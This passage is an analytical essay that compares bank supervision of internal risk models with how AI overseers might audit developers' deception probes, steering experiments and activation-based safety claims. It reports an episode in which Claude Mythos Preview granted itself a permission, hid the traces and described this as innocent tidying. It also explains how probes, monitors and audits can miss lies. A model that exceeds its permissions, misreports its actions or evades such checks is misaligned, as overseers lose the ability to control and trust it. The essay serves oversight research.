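| The test leaves out lies that the probe misses | Missed | Missed | Found if the new cases include them |
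| The probe reacts to wording instead of lying | Missed | Missed | Found if the new cases control for wording |
| The researchers labelled sincere statements as lies | Missed | Missed | Found if the evaluator checks what the AI model believes |
| A steering direction does not represent its label | Missed | Missed | Found if the evaluator tests other directions |

The last row applies to Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator that suppressed the same directions at the same strength should get about the same small changes in behaviour. To learn whether those directions capture awareness of being tested, the evaluator would have to derive its own directions from different prompts and compare the results.

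An independent measurement is harder to interpret when it differs from the developer's. When banks' risk models disagreed about the Basel Committee's test portfolio, nobody knew which was right. Planted lies make the comparison easier because the evaluator usually knows the answers. But an evaluator who changes both the lies and the probe can't tell which change caused the gap. The sensible order is to run the developer's code first, then new code on the same data, then the developer's probe on new lies, and finally a new probe. Each step changes one thing, so any difference that appears has fewer possible causes.

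### Equal access for outside evaluators

In their joint statement of May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, propose that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators had. A developer could give them less only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well. If the developer had steered a model to reduce its awareness of being tested, it would have to give outside evaluators an interface that does the same. Whatever the developer did internally, outside evaluators should have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its intermediate activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further.

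As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the rule also helps an overseer avoid a long argument about how much access is enough. A developer that needed activations to reach its own conclusion can hardly claim they are irrelevant to anyone checking that conclusion.

Apollo also argues, less convincingly, that training can suppress signals in the activations less easily than signals in the text. Cooney and colleagues got poor results from probes on AI models trained to conceal a behaviour, which is a reason not to assume this. Evaluators still need activations because some claims rest on them, even if activations are not always the better evidence.

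Equal access could also let a developer limit what it had to share by doing less internal research. A developer that did no steering of its own, for example, would owe outsiders no steering interface. The minimum list reduces this problem because it includes activations in every case. Evaluators would also need to be able to supply their own directions to the steering interface. If they can only switch the developer's directions on and off, they can repeat its experiment but can't test whether the directions are labeled correctly.

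### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues consider how much confidence an audit should give and what that would cost, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost figures are rough estimates, and their dates are what they expected in January 2026, assuming enough investment.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries, written reasoning and next-token scores | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
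| 2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, test logs, safety documents and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of all AI models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

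Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of auditing as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would not check a claim based on activations. An overseer that wanted to rely on such a claim would need at least the second level. At that level, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations, use some access to internals to look for sandbagging, and check that the AI model they audited is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch carelessness and the selective reporting of good results, but not sophisticated fraud.

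How well a sample works depends on its size and on who chooses it. Suppose a company has run 50 internal evaluations and three contain errors that repetition would reveal. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance that at least one of the three is among them is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 50%

If the company picks the ten, the chance may be close to zero. An overseer could raise it to 100% for the evaluations that matter most by requiring the auditor to reproduce every result the safety case relies on and sample only the rest.

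Brundage and colleagues place thorough study of the AI model's internals at the third level, which they considered very difficult at the time. But they want auditors at all levels to be able to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. They also borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, and a separate body should settle disputes about whether the reason was good. This seems right for activation-based evidence, since a developer that doesn't want to open its probe to an auditor can leave the probe out of its safety case.

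### A six-step protocol

Seth and Sankarapu make the most detailed proposal for activation-based evidence, a voluntary pilot that extends the access evaluators already get before a release. They specify each step precisely enough for two laboratories to carry it out independently.

The developer first states its claim in the form "the AI model reliably does X in context C". An evaluator must be able to test the claim on a set of cases that it controls. One example is the claim that an AI model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. This requirement is useful, but it excludes the claim that an overseer would most like to check, that the AI model has no hidden objective, because nobody has a set of natural cases with known answers. A developer could instead claim that its AI model truthfully reports its own actions in coding tasks, and the evaluator could test that on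 planted lies.

For the second step, the developer supplies three lines of evidence alongside the usual refusal rates:

- a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, such as a refusal;
- a patching result that identifies parts of the AI model whose removal makes refusals fall below a threshold;
- a comparison from before and after safety training, to show that the probe's direction or the relevant parts emerged during that training.

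In the third step, the evaluator or another independent body sets minimum results before anyone runs the evaluation. The developer can agree to stricter minimums but not weaker ones. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios that the developer has not used. Removing the identified parts must change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The change from before to after training must be positive.

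These minimums are less demanding than they look. Suppose that a probe's scores for honest and deceptive responses follow normal distributions of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the two averages are

√2 × 1.645 ≈ 2.33

standard deviations apart. A threshold that only 1% of honest responses exceed is also 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. It therefore falls exactly on the average for deceptive responses, and a probe that just passes will miss half of the lies. The result is also subject to chance. With 100 lies and 100 honest responses, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.93 would measure 0.95 or more about one time in seven. The overseer should therefore fix the number of cases as well, and add a minimum catch rate at a stated false-positive rate.

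The minimum for patching depends on how much the refusal rate normally varies. If an AI model refuses 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between test runs, a fall to 96.5% meets the minimum. Removing the parts would have some effect, but the model would still refuse nearly all dangerous requests. The separate threshold in the second step is therefore important. The minimum for the comparison is even weaker, because chance alone would produce a positive difference about half the time if training had changed nothing.

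In the fourth step, the evaluator reproduces all three lines inside a secure enclave, where the weights and training data stay sealed. The evaluator follows the developer's published code and records any deviation. The enclave can certify which code and weights it used, but this step still mainly repeats the developer's work. However, the evaluator uses its own test cases, so the protocol could reveal a probe that fails on new lies. To catch errors in the code, the evaluator should also write its own version, at least for the scoring and the threshold.

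The fifth step fixes the amount of computing beforehand, for example one day on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The limit keeps costs predictable and stops an evaluator from running tests until one fails. A day is generous for probes. At 40% of its top speed, the chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. An AI model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to read a token, so one day covers roughly 250 million tokens, or 250,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens.

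Patching uses the budget much faster. If the AI model has 80 layers, patching every layer at every token of one 1,000-token prompt takes 80,000 runs and 80 million tokens. A single pair of inputs would therefore use about a third of the budget. Reusing parts of the calculation would reduce the computation needed, but the evaluator would probably still have to check the places the developer had named instead of searching for others.

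In the last step, the evaluator publishes a report whatever the result, with a verdict of reproduced, partly reproduced or not reproduced. This prevents a developer from commissioning several evaluations and showing only the best one. Developers may find this condition the hardest to accept, since none of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored had committed to it.

The protocol is not yet feasible in full for the largest AI models. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can support probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models with 405 billion or more, they describe full patching as an aspiration, because current enclaves can't run models that large without excessive slowdown. Comparing a model before and after safety training has another obstacle, because the developer would have to give access to the earlier weights, which competitors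 would value.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe can reproduce perfectly without measuring what matters, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply with the main argument for their protocol, that three lines of evidence are harder to fake than one and less likely to all be wrong in the same way. For the AI models that worry overseers most, though, an evaluator might have only the probe, which would weaken this argument. Even with all three lines, agreement would be less convincing if they came from the same prompts. If refusals and other answers consistently differ in wording, for example, all three methods could be detecting the wording instead of what they are meant to measure.

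Seth and Sankarapu also say they would substantially revise their position if pilots over two to three years showed that the three lines distinguish safe AI models from skilfully deceptive ones no better than good behavioural tests do. Their goal for 2028 is a 72-hour audit that produces a certificate a developer could include in a submission under the AI Act. The certificate would give the probe's AUROC, the patching result and a code that identifies the enclave's contents. They compare it to the records that banks keep to support their capital figures. The comparison is fair for the record-keeping, but a bank's figures are also checked against a year of trading results.

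### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees next-token probabilities can work out details of an AI model's design, and that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. (Gradients show how small changes to the weights would affect the output.) A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model that never refuses requests to plan a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

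Other industries have also had to share confidential information while protecting it. Companies preparing a merger let a small separate team see confidential data, and auditors read sensitive documents in a supervised room. An AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through an interface, with accounts that expire and a log of every action. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, has begun to match types of access with risks and safeguards, but only for private evaluators and researchers, not for government regulators.

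A developer can let an evaluator use a probe while revealing much less than the full activations. The evaluator could submit the probe's weights, w, and bias, b, and receive only the score, w·h + b, where h is the layer's activations for one token. If h contains 8,192 values, the evaluator would need scores from 8,192 different probes on the same token to calculate them all. A limit of 20 probes would let it test several ideas about deception while learning only 20 combinations of those values. Training a new probe requires more information, but this could happen inside an enclave that releases only the finished probe and its results.

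Enclaves remain the least tested part of this answer. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used H100 enclaves for an evaluation that protected both sides' secrets, but the trial covered only small systems not in commercial use. Until the technology improves, an evaluator that needs full access to a large AI model's internals will probably have to work at the developer's offices or on its servers.

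The comparison with banks is less reassuring on security. Supervisors routinely see trading positions that competitors would pay for, and must by law keep them secret. But a stolen list of positions loses most of its value within days or weeks, whereas a thief could use stolen model weights for as long as the AI model remained useful. The risk of theft is a good argument against giving a regulator its own copy of the weights, but a weak one against letting inspectors run tests where the weights are already stored.

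Secrecy can also limit what a regulator learns after an audit. The Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. A regulator that sees only the redacted version can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. The European rules handle this better, because experts who work for the Commission must protect business secrets but also keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission.

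Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer can record the lies an evaluator plants to test a probe, it can train its next probe on them, and the next test will overstate how many lies that probe catches. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that hide the evaluator's work from the developer. This conflicts with the developer's wish to log everything an evaluator does. A workable compromise might be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

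## Penalties, withdrawal and the fallback

An evaluator's finding that a measurement is wrong has little effect unless the overseer can act on it. Bank supervisors can respond in several ways short of a ban, and the Basel Committee's rules set out roughly when to use each.

### From questions to loss of permission

The supervisor's mildest response is to discuss with the bank whether its explanations, which it must give for every exception, point to a fault in the risk model. Some exceptions can be left out of the count. If the loss came from a risk factor with too few real prices, the bank already holds separate capital for that factor, and the supervisor can disregard the exception if this capital exceeds the whole loss. In an example from the Basel Committee, a desk loses €1.5 million on a day when its VaR is €1 million. Separate capital of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million excess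 but not the whole loss, so the exception would still count.

Starting with the fifth exception, the supervisor raises the bank's multiplier in steps from 1.5 to a maximum of 2.0. It can also raise the multiplier further for weaknesses in how the bank runs its risk model.

The next step is to stop a single trading desk from using its risk model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a desk has an even chance of crossing the 99% limit only when its VaR is about 30% too low. One desk's failure can also end the bank's permission to use models on its other desks, because desks that pass the tests must account for at least 10% of the bank's capital requirement for market risk. If passing desks account for 12% and one that contributes 3 percentage points fails, the share falls below 10% and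 the whole bank has to use the standardised approach.

Finally, the supervisor can withdraw permission for the entire risk model once the bank reaches the red zone, or earlier if the supervisor finds severe problems with the model's basic integrity.

Getting permission back takes time, because exceptions stay on a desk's record for 12 months. If a desk had 13 exceptions in October and fixed its risk model in November, it would normally have to wait until the following October for the old exceptions to drop out of the count.

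### What under-reporting costs a bank

Take a bank whose true risk is 1 unit. If it reports honestly and stays in the green zone, it holds 1.5 units of capital. If it reports only 70% of its risk, it holds 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 units until the exceptions accumulate. The supervisor then raises the multiplier to the maximum, and the bank holds

0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4 units

So the bank holds less capital than an honest one even after the supervisor imposes the full increase. The maximum multiplier would bring its capital back to 1.5 times its actual risk only if the bank reported at least 75% of that risk.

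The table extends the calculation to other levels of under-reporting. It assumes that daily results are independent and normally distributed, and that the bank understates every risk figure by the same percentage. The average multiplier is slightly above 1.5 even for an honest bank, because chance alone sometimes produces enough exceptions to raise the multiplier.

| Share of true risk reported | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Average multiplier | Average capital held |
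|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 1.84 | 1.47 |
| 70% | 12.9 | 1.98 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 30.6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the amber zone, the higher multiplier roughly replaces the capital that the bank left out, as the Committee intended, but adds no penalty, like collecting unpaid tax without a fine. Beyond the red line, the multiplier stays at 2.0 however much capital the bank leaves out, so it no longer makes up the shortfall. The table also leaves out what the bank saves before the supervisor reacts.

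Withdrawal can deter, but only if banks expect it. Suppose a desk needs 6 units of capital under an honest risk model and 10 under the standardised approach. By reporting 70% of its risk, the bank holds 4.2 units in the first year and saves 1.8. In the second year it holds 5.6 and saves 0.4, unless the supervisor withdraws permission, in which case it holds 10 and pays 4 more than an honest bank. If w is the chance of withdrawal, the bank breaks even when

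1.8 + 0.4(1 − w) = 4w

which gives w = 50%. If the bank expects to lose permission for three years, the right-hand side becomes 12w and a chance of about 18% is enough. A real bank also has to think about its reputation, its share price and possible charges of fraud. But shading uses permitted methods, so fraud charges are unlikely, and most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing the risk model.

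### National Australia Bank

Australia's bank regulator, APRA, withdrew National Australia Bank's permission to use its own market risk model in March 2004, after unauthorised trading in currency options had cost the bank A$360 million. According to the Risk.net article *NAB releases Apra report*, APRA did so partly because the bank's VaR for the currency options was inaccurate. APRA put the bank on the standard method and ordered it to raise its capital to 10% of risk-weighted assets. The latest published figure was 9.7%, or A$24.5 billion, so the bank needed roughly A$0.7 billion more, before counting any increase from the change of method. APRA also barred the bank from trading currency options for its own account or with corporate customers until it had fixed the problems.

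The bank stayed open, and the sanctions did not change its credit rating, which Standard & Poor's had lowered earlier that month. But they did restrict what the bank could do with its money. *NAB's Flexibility Restrained After APRA's Report into Currency Options Trading* (Standard & Poor's, 2004) reports that the bank ended a share buyback programme.

The bank's recovery took almost three years. Its options desk reopened in May 2005. By then the bank had submitted work on 72 of APRA's 81 requirements, and 30 had been closed (East & Partners, *NAB to reopen its FX options desk*, 2005). APRA let the bank use its risk model again from January 1, 2007, and dropped the 10% target at about the same time (Tyson-Chan, *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed*, 2006).

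APRA used the whole range of its powers, but the case is a poor example of early detection. APRA had raised concerns about risk management with the bank's board in January 2003 (AAP, *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003*, 2004), more than a year before it withdrew permission. The bank's own risk system had also produced warnings, which line managers ignored. APRA finally withdrew permission because of a public loss and a breakdown of controls. A bank with an equally inaccurate VaR and no rogue traders might well have kept its permission.

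Comparable public cases in Britain and the euro area are hard to find. Supervisors keep most of their dealings with banks confidential, so some withdrawals may never have been made public. The ECB's large review of risk models produced thousands of findings, but these mostly led to restrictions and adjustments, and the banks kept their models.

### Why supervisors hold back

Withdrawal raises a bank's capital requirement at a bad time, because a bank with many exceptions has usually just lost money, and new capital is then expensive. The bank may respond by selling assets in a falling market or by lending less. A supervisor who expects this has good reason to prefer a higher multiplier and a promise to repair the risk model, even though the bank may learn that withdrawal is unlikely.

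If markets change suddenly and accurate risk models at many banks produce exceptions at once, the Basel Committee allows supervisors to let desks keep their models, provided they adapt them as quickly as practicable. The Committee reserves this for "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances". The allowance is sensible, but banks also seem to shade their figures most in a crisis, so it would benefit some that had done so.

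Authorities may also be lenient with their own country's banks. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority required 61 banks to have a core capital ratio of 9% by the following June, up from 5%. It left national authorities to approve each bank's plan. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) compared these banks with European banks that were not subject to the new requirement.

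They looked at a part of the capital calculation that doesn't involve risk models. A bank calculates its regulatory capital by taking the equity in its accounts and deducting items that might be worthless in a crisis. One such item is the right to pay less tax on future profits, which is useless to a bank that makes none. Smaller deductions raise the official capital ratio without any new money coming in. For a bank with a 9% ratio, cutting deductions by one dollar raises the ratio about as much as cutting risk-weighted assets by ten dollars.

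The average bank in the exercise raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. Smaller deductions from capital accounted for 0.80 points, lower risk-weighted assets for 0.61 and additional equity for only 0.60. Without the change in deductions, these banks would not have improved materially compared with banks outside the exercise. The price of insuring their debt against default did not fall relative to other banks, which suggests that investors were not impressed. Some national authorities had helped banks raise their ratios, for example by turning uncertain tax claims into credits with a government guarantee.

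The inflation was greater in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where lending seemed likely to tighten. Gropp and colleagues found no evidence that large banks had captured their supervisors or that elections mattered. They warn against a strong causal reading because the sample covers few countries. The study is only indirect evidence about the withdrawal of risk models, but it suggests that a supervisor may be lenient because it fears for the economy, even if it is not corrupt or especially close to the bankers.

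### What a bank falls back on

APRA could withdraw approval of a bank's risk model without closing the bank because a standard method already existed. Without that method, it would have had to choose between accepting a VaR it did not trust and stopping the bank from trading.

The fallback also has to be stricter than the risk model in most cases. The desk described earlier needed 8 units of capital under its risk model and 5 under the standardised approach, so losing permission to use the model would reward it with a lower capital requirement.

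The output floor uses the standardised approach to limit the benefit of a risk model that the bank keeps. Under the international agreement of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what the standardised approaches give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 0.725 × the standardised figure

Suppose the standardised figure is 100 and a bank's honest figure would be 80. If the bank reports only 70% of its true risk, its figure is 56, but the floor raises this to 72.5, so underreporting saves it 7.5 instead of 24. The floor also applies to a bank whose risk really is 56. That bank gets no credit for the last 16.5 units and has less reason to become safer.

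The leverage ratio is a cruder requirement that compares capital with total exposures and ignores risk, so no risk model can lower it. The Basel minimum is 3%, so a bank with $1,000 billion of assets needs $30 billion of capital, whatever it owns. If its risk-weighted assets are $300 billion, the basic 8% requirement is only $24 billion, and the leverage ratio sets the amount it must hold. The bank could then move into riskier assets, raising its risk-weighted assets to $375 billion, without needing more capital. The 1988 rules had the same problem, which is a reason to set the leverage ratio low enough that it seldom determines how much capital a bank needs. American regulators changed the ratio for the largest banks in November 2025 so that it would act as a backstop and not discourage low-risk business, such as trading in US government debt, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

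### The American proposal of March 2026

US regulators have proposed reducing the role of banks' own models. The largest American banks now calculate their capital twice, once by standard rules and once partly with their own models, and the stricter result applies (Holland & Knight, 2026). On March 19, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a single calculation that would end the use of internal models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Banks could still use models for market risk, where data are frequent enough to calibrate them reliably, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

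The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Regulatory Capital* (2026) that the agencies want requirements that are simpler, more consistent across banks and easier for supervisors and investors to assess. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the end of credit-risk models the proposal's most significant departure from the international standard. She said it would lead to higher charges than foreign banks face (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026).

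Her position is significant because the wider package is lenient. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the package would lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 2.4%, or by 4.8% when combined with planned changes to the stress tests. Regulators who wanted to reduce the burden on banks still chose to drop the banks' own models of loan risk.

Banks would still do some self-assessment. American law bars regulators from relying on credit-rating agencies, so a bank would decide for itself whether a company meets the definition of investment grade. If it does, the loan would get a risk weight of 65%, and the company would no longer need securities listed on an exchange to qualify. A bank that used to skew its default estimates could skew this judgement instead, though a yes-or-no decision would give it less room to do so than a scale.

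For market risk, the OCC describes the new standardised approach as a "credible fallback". Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal partly because of how it uses that fallback. The proposal drops the output floor for market risk and caps a bank's capital charge at the standardised amount. Suppose that amount is 10 units and the risk model gives a charge of 9 with a multiplier of 1.5. Raising the multiplier to 2.0 would bring the charge to 12, but a cap applied after the multiplier would hold it at 10, reducing the penalty from 3 units to 1.

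A cap has some merit. Without one, a bank that models its risks honestly and gets a high figure could have to hold more capital than a bank with no model, and might stop building models. But the cap also means that a bank whose own calculation calls for 8 units of capital could hold 5 because the standard formula misses the risk. Barr also regretted the loss of the second calculation, since different methods assess risk differently and the largest banks could easily continue to do both. His case seems stronger on this point, because the standardised figure takes little work to produce and a supervisor could use a large gap between the two results to decide where to look.

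How much the trading rules would relax depends on which requirements are counted. Staff told Barr that core capital requirements for market risk alone would fall by about 6% after the stress-test changes, but that requirements for all trading-related activities, including derivatives and operational risk, would rise moderately.

Banks fought a stricter version in 2023, and the agencies issued the new one in 2026 after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash". Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported the more practical complaint that the new version set no deadline, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources for the work.

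The rules were not final in the first week of December 2026, and the final text may differ from the proposal. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on December 1 that Bowman expected a vote by the end of the year. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter, wrote that the Federal Reserve had scheduled it for December 10.

Under the proposal, American regulators would let banks keep using their own models where prices are available every day, but not where losses are rare and slow to appear. This distinction matters more to an AI overseer than the proposal's date, because claims about deception in AI models belong in the second group.

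### Sanctions for a developer

An AI overseer could use a similar series of responses. It would first ask the developer to explain each planted lie the developer's probe missed beyond the stated rate. If the explanations were poor, it could assume a higher miss rate than the developer had measured. It could then stop accepting the probe in one setting, such as coding, but still accept it for customer-support chats. After that, it could refuse all of the developer's activation-based evidence.

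The discount has the same weakness as the multiplier. Suppose an AI model may go on general release only if its deception rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the overseer multiplies the developer's estimate by 1.5 to be safe. If the true rate is 0.7 in 10,000, a developer that reports it honestly has an adjusted rate of 1.05 and fails. A developer that reports only 70% of the true rate, or 0.49, has an adjusted rate of about 0.74 and passes. Even if the overseer had caught it underreporting before and raised the factor to 2.0, its adjusted rate would be 0.98 and it would still pass.

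A bank that under-reports its risk also produces exceptions, whereas the lies that a developer's measurements miss may never come to light. Because detection is less likely, the penalty has to be larger or last longer. If the loss of permission applied only to one AI model, the developer could replace that model within months and avoid most of the penalty. The loss should therefore apply to the developer's measurement procedure and carry over to later AI models until an outside evaluator has tested a corrected procedure on fresh planted lies. Such a test might take only a few weeks, so an overseer that wants to deter under-reporting would also have to set a minimum period, as the 12-month record does for a trading desk.

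### What applies when the evidence fails

Bank supervisors had a formula ready for banks without risk models, but no such formula exists for AI. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what a developer must do if it has no acceptable internal evidence. An overseer could choose one of four defaults or combine them.

A regulator can order a delay only before a release, when it is the easiest option. Each day of delay costs the developer money, which is useful for deterrence, but the delay makes nobody safer unless someone uses the time to test or repair the AI model. The developer may also keep using the model internally.

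Restricted release is closer to what APRA did. APRA let the bank continue most of its business but not trade the options it had measured badly. Likewise, if an overseer rejected a probe for long coding tasks, the developer could still offer the AI model for ordinary conversation, as long as the evidence for that use did not depend on the same probe. Restriction also lets experience accumulate at a smaller scale. It works less well if customers can easily turn a permitted use into a forbidden one, for instance by connecting a chat service to their own software tools.

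Stronger safeguards are the closest equivalent to extra capital, because they limit the damage if the AI model is worse than it looks. The overseer might require a person to approve certain actions, or a separate system to monitor them. These safeguards must not share the weakness of the evidence they replace. A developer that loses credit for a deception probe should not be able to compensate with a monitor that treats what the AI model writes as true, as one of Anthropic's monitors did on the Mythos 5 transcript.

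Behavioural tests alone may be enough to support a narrow claim, but not the claim that an AI model has no concealed objective. They are also the cheapest and most tempting default.

If behavioural tests were the only default, developers would also be encouraged to withhold bad news. Suppose an AI model passes every behavioural test, but the developer's probe raises a worrying number of alarms. If developers without a probe can release on the tests alone, the developer with the probe would be better off if the overseer rejected it, or if it had never been submitted. That developer is like the desk that needs less capital under the standardised approach. The American cap would build this outcome into the rules for banks, because an unfavourable internal figure could never raise the capital requirement above the standard one.

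To avoid this, the overseer could make the default stricter than the terms for a developer with good internal evidence, and require developers to report any serious internal warning whether or not they rely on the probe. A reasonable default for a highly capable AI model might be restricted release with stronger safeguards. The overseer could require behavioural tests in every case, and delay release only for developers that could not meet these conditions.

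### A floor under the other requirements

A floor would limit how far good internal evidence could relax other requirements. Suppose the default for an AI model that acts on customers' computers is 1,000 hours of outside testing and human review of 10% of its riskier actions. With a floor at the Basel level of 72.5%, excellent evidence from an activation probe could reduce these to 725 hours and 7.25%, but no further. If the probe turned out to be worthless, most of the protection would remain.

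The percentage has no special justification for AI, and some safeguards cannot be expressed as percentages. For example, a developer either can or cannot shut down an AI model within minutes. For these safeguards, the floor would be a list of requirements that no internal measurement can replace, which might include outside behavioural tests, records of incidents and a working way to withdraw the model.

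An overseer could add a limit that, like the leverage ratio for banks, ignores measurements of risk. For example, it could cap the number of customers who can use a new AI model in its first month, whatever the safety evidence. The cap would be easy to check and hard to manipulate. But it would treat a safe model and a dangerous one alike, so if it were the only limit that mattered, developers would gain nothing by building the safer one.

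Floors give firms less reason to improve their measurements, as banks said of the common formula in the 1990s. For activation-based evidence, this drawback seems small at present because the best detectors still miss many lies. An overseer could lower the floor later, once the measurements had done well in tests on varied planted cases for several generations of AI models. Introducing a floor would be harder after developers had come to rely on having none.

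### Products that people already depend on

All of these responses are easier before a model is released. Once businesses rely on it for their daily work, halting it would hurt innocent customers, and the overseer would have to justify that visible damage by citing a probe that might have failed. A national government might also hesitate if the country's economy depended on a few developers. The European capital exercise suggests that supervisors are most lenient when they fear the economic effects of strictness, as the overseer of a widely used model would.

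Sanctions that stop short of a halt are therefore more believable. The overseer could remove permission for one use, freeze the number of new customers or suspend the AI model's access to certain tools. It could also require the developer to keep the last approved model ready for service, so that customers could go back to it. They would lose some performance and might have to change some of their software, but they would still have a product. This fallback requires spare computing capacity, and it fails if the older model has the same flaw. The developer should therefore rehearse the switch before the overseer needs it, and retest the older model whenever someone discovers a new kind of failure.

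The hardest case would be a flaw in a method that every developer uses. If researchers showed that a common type of deception probe misses a class of lies, the overseer would have to reject the evidence for many AI models at the same time. Like a bank supervisor in a market crisis, it would probably let the models stay in use while the developers looked for a better method. It could still set a fixed end date for that permission and apply the stronger safeguards until then. Those conditions would be much easier to enforce if the overseer had written them into the original approvals.

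## The argument for acceptance, premise by premise

The argument for giving weight to activation-based evidence has four premises:

1. Behavioural tests cannot establish some properties that overseers care about, such as the absence of hidden objectives.
2. Internal measurements carry information about those properties.
3. For now, developers are in the best position to make these measurements.
4. Overseers can detect or deter error and shading.

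If all four premises hold, an overseer that ignores the evidence gives up information it can't easily get elsewhere. How much weight the evidence deserves is a separate question.

### Behavioural tests and hidden objectives

Seth and Sankarapu defend the first premise with the example of two AI models that behave identically in tests, although only one has a hidden objective. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe a test for developers based on a similar example. A tester might prepare 100 AI models, an unknown number of them deceptive. The developer must identify the deceptive ones using only inputs to which all the models respond in the same way. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have to guess.

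Others think behavioural tests can be enough within a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Seth and Sankarapu link this view to work by Buhl and colleagues and by the UK AI Security Institute. Its supporters can point out that aviation regulators accept estimates that a failure is very unlikely and don't require proof that it is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while neither is true of AI models.

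*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point using crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, but nobody has a theory of AI models that supports this kind of inference. The researchers gave 11 AI models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions with the same meaning. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20. These models were fairly small and newer ones may be steadier, but a developer would still need some reason to expect good behaviour outside the tested conditions.

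A different objection comes from work on AI control, which aims to limit what an AI model can do so that the risk stays low even if the model has a hidden objective. With such limits in place, an overseer might not need to know whether the model has one. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control and internal evidence address different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. This reply seems weak, because an overseer mainly wants to prevent harm and could often accept a claim about the controls instead. Control is a realistic alternative when a developer runs a model on its own monitored servers, but less so when millions of customers connect the model to their own tools.

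Behavioural methods can also uncover hidden behaviour. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did not read the model's activations, and it succeeded in 58% of attempts. That is useful for finding a flaw, but the 42% failure rate matters to an overseer who wants to know that no flaw remains. The first premise therefore holds for claims that no flaw remains, although an overseer can sometimes avoid relying on such a claim.

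### What internal measurements add

An episode from the testing of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the second premise. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model added code to a file to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Internal signals that researchers associate with "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active at the time, and a tool that puts activations into words described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A reviewer who saw only the model's explanation might have accepted it. But the edits to the file were suspicious in themselves, and one episode is little evidence of how often the tools miss such behaviour.

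Critics say the methods are too immature. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. It points out that Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders after disappointing results, including worse performance than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

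This criticism applies mainly to attempts to trace individual neurons and circuits. The same essay favours studying patterns spread across many neurons, which is roughly what linear probes and steering directions do. Neel Nanda, who leads work on such methods at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, says he used to believe that internal methods were the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument for that view applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to internal methods. Flaws in behavioural tests are not evidence that internal methods work. He expects neither to be highly reliable against an AI far smarter than people, but he would still use both because they may fail in different cases.

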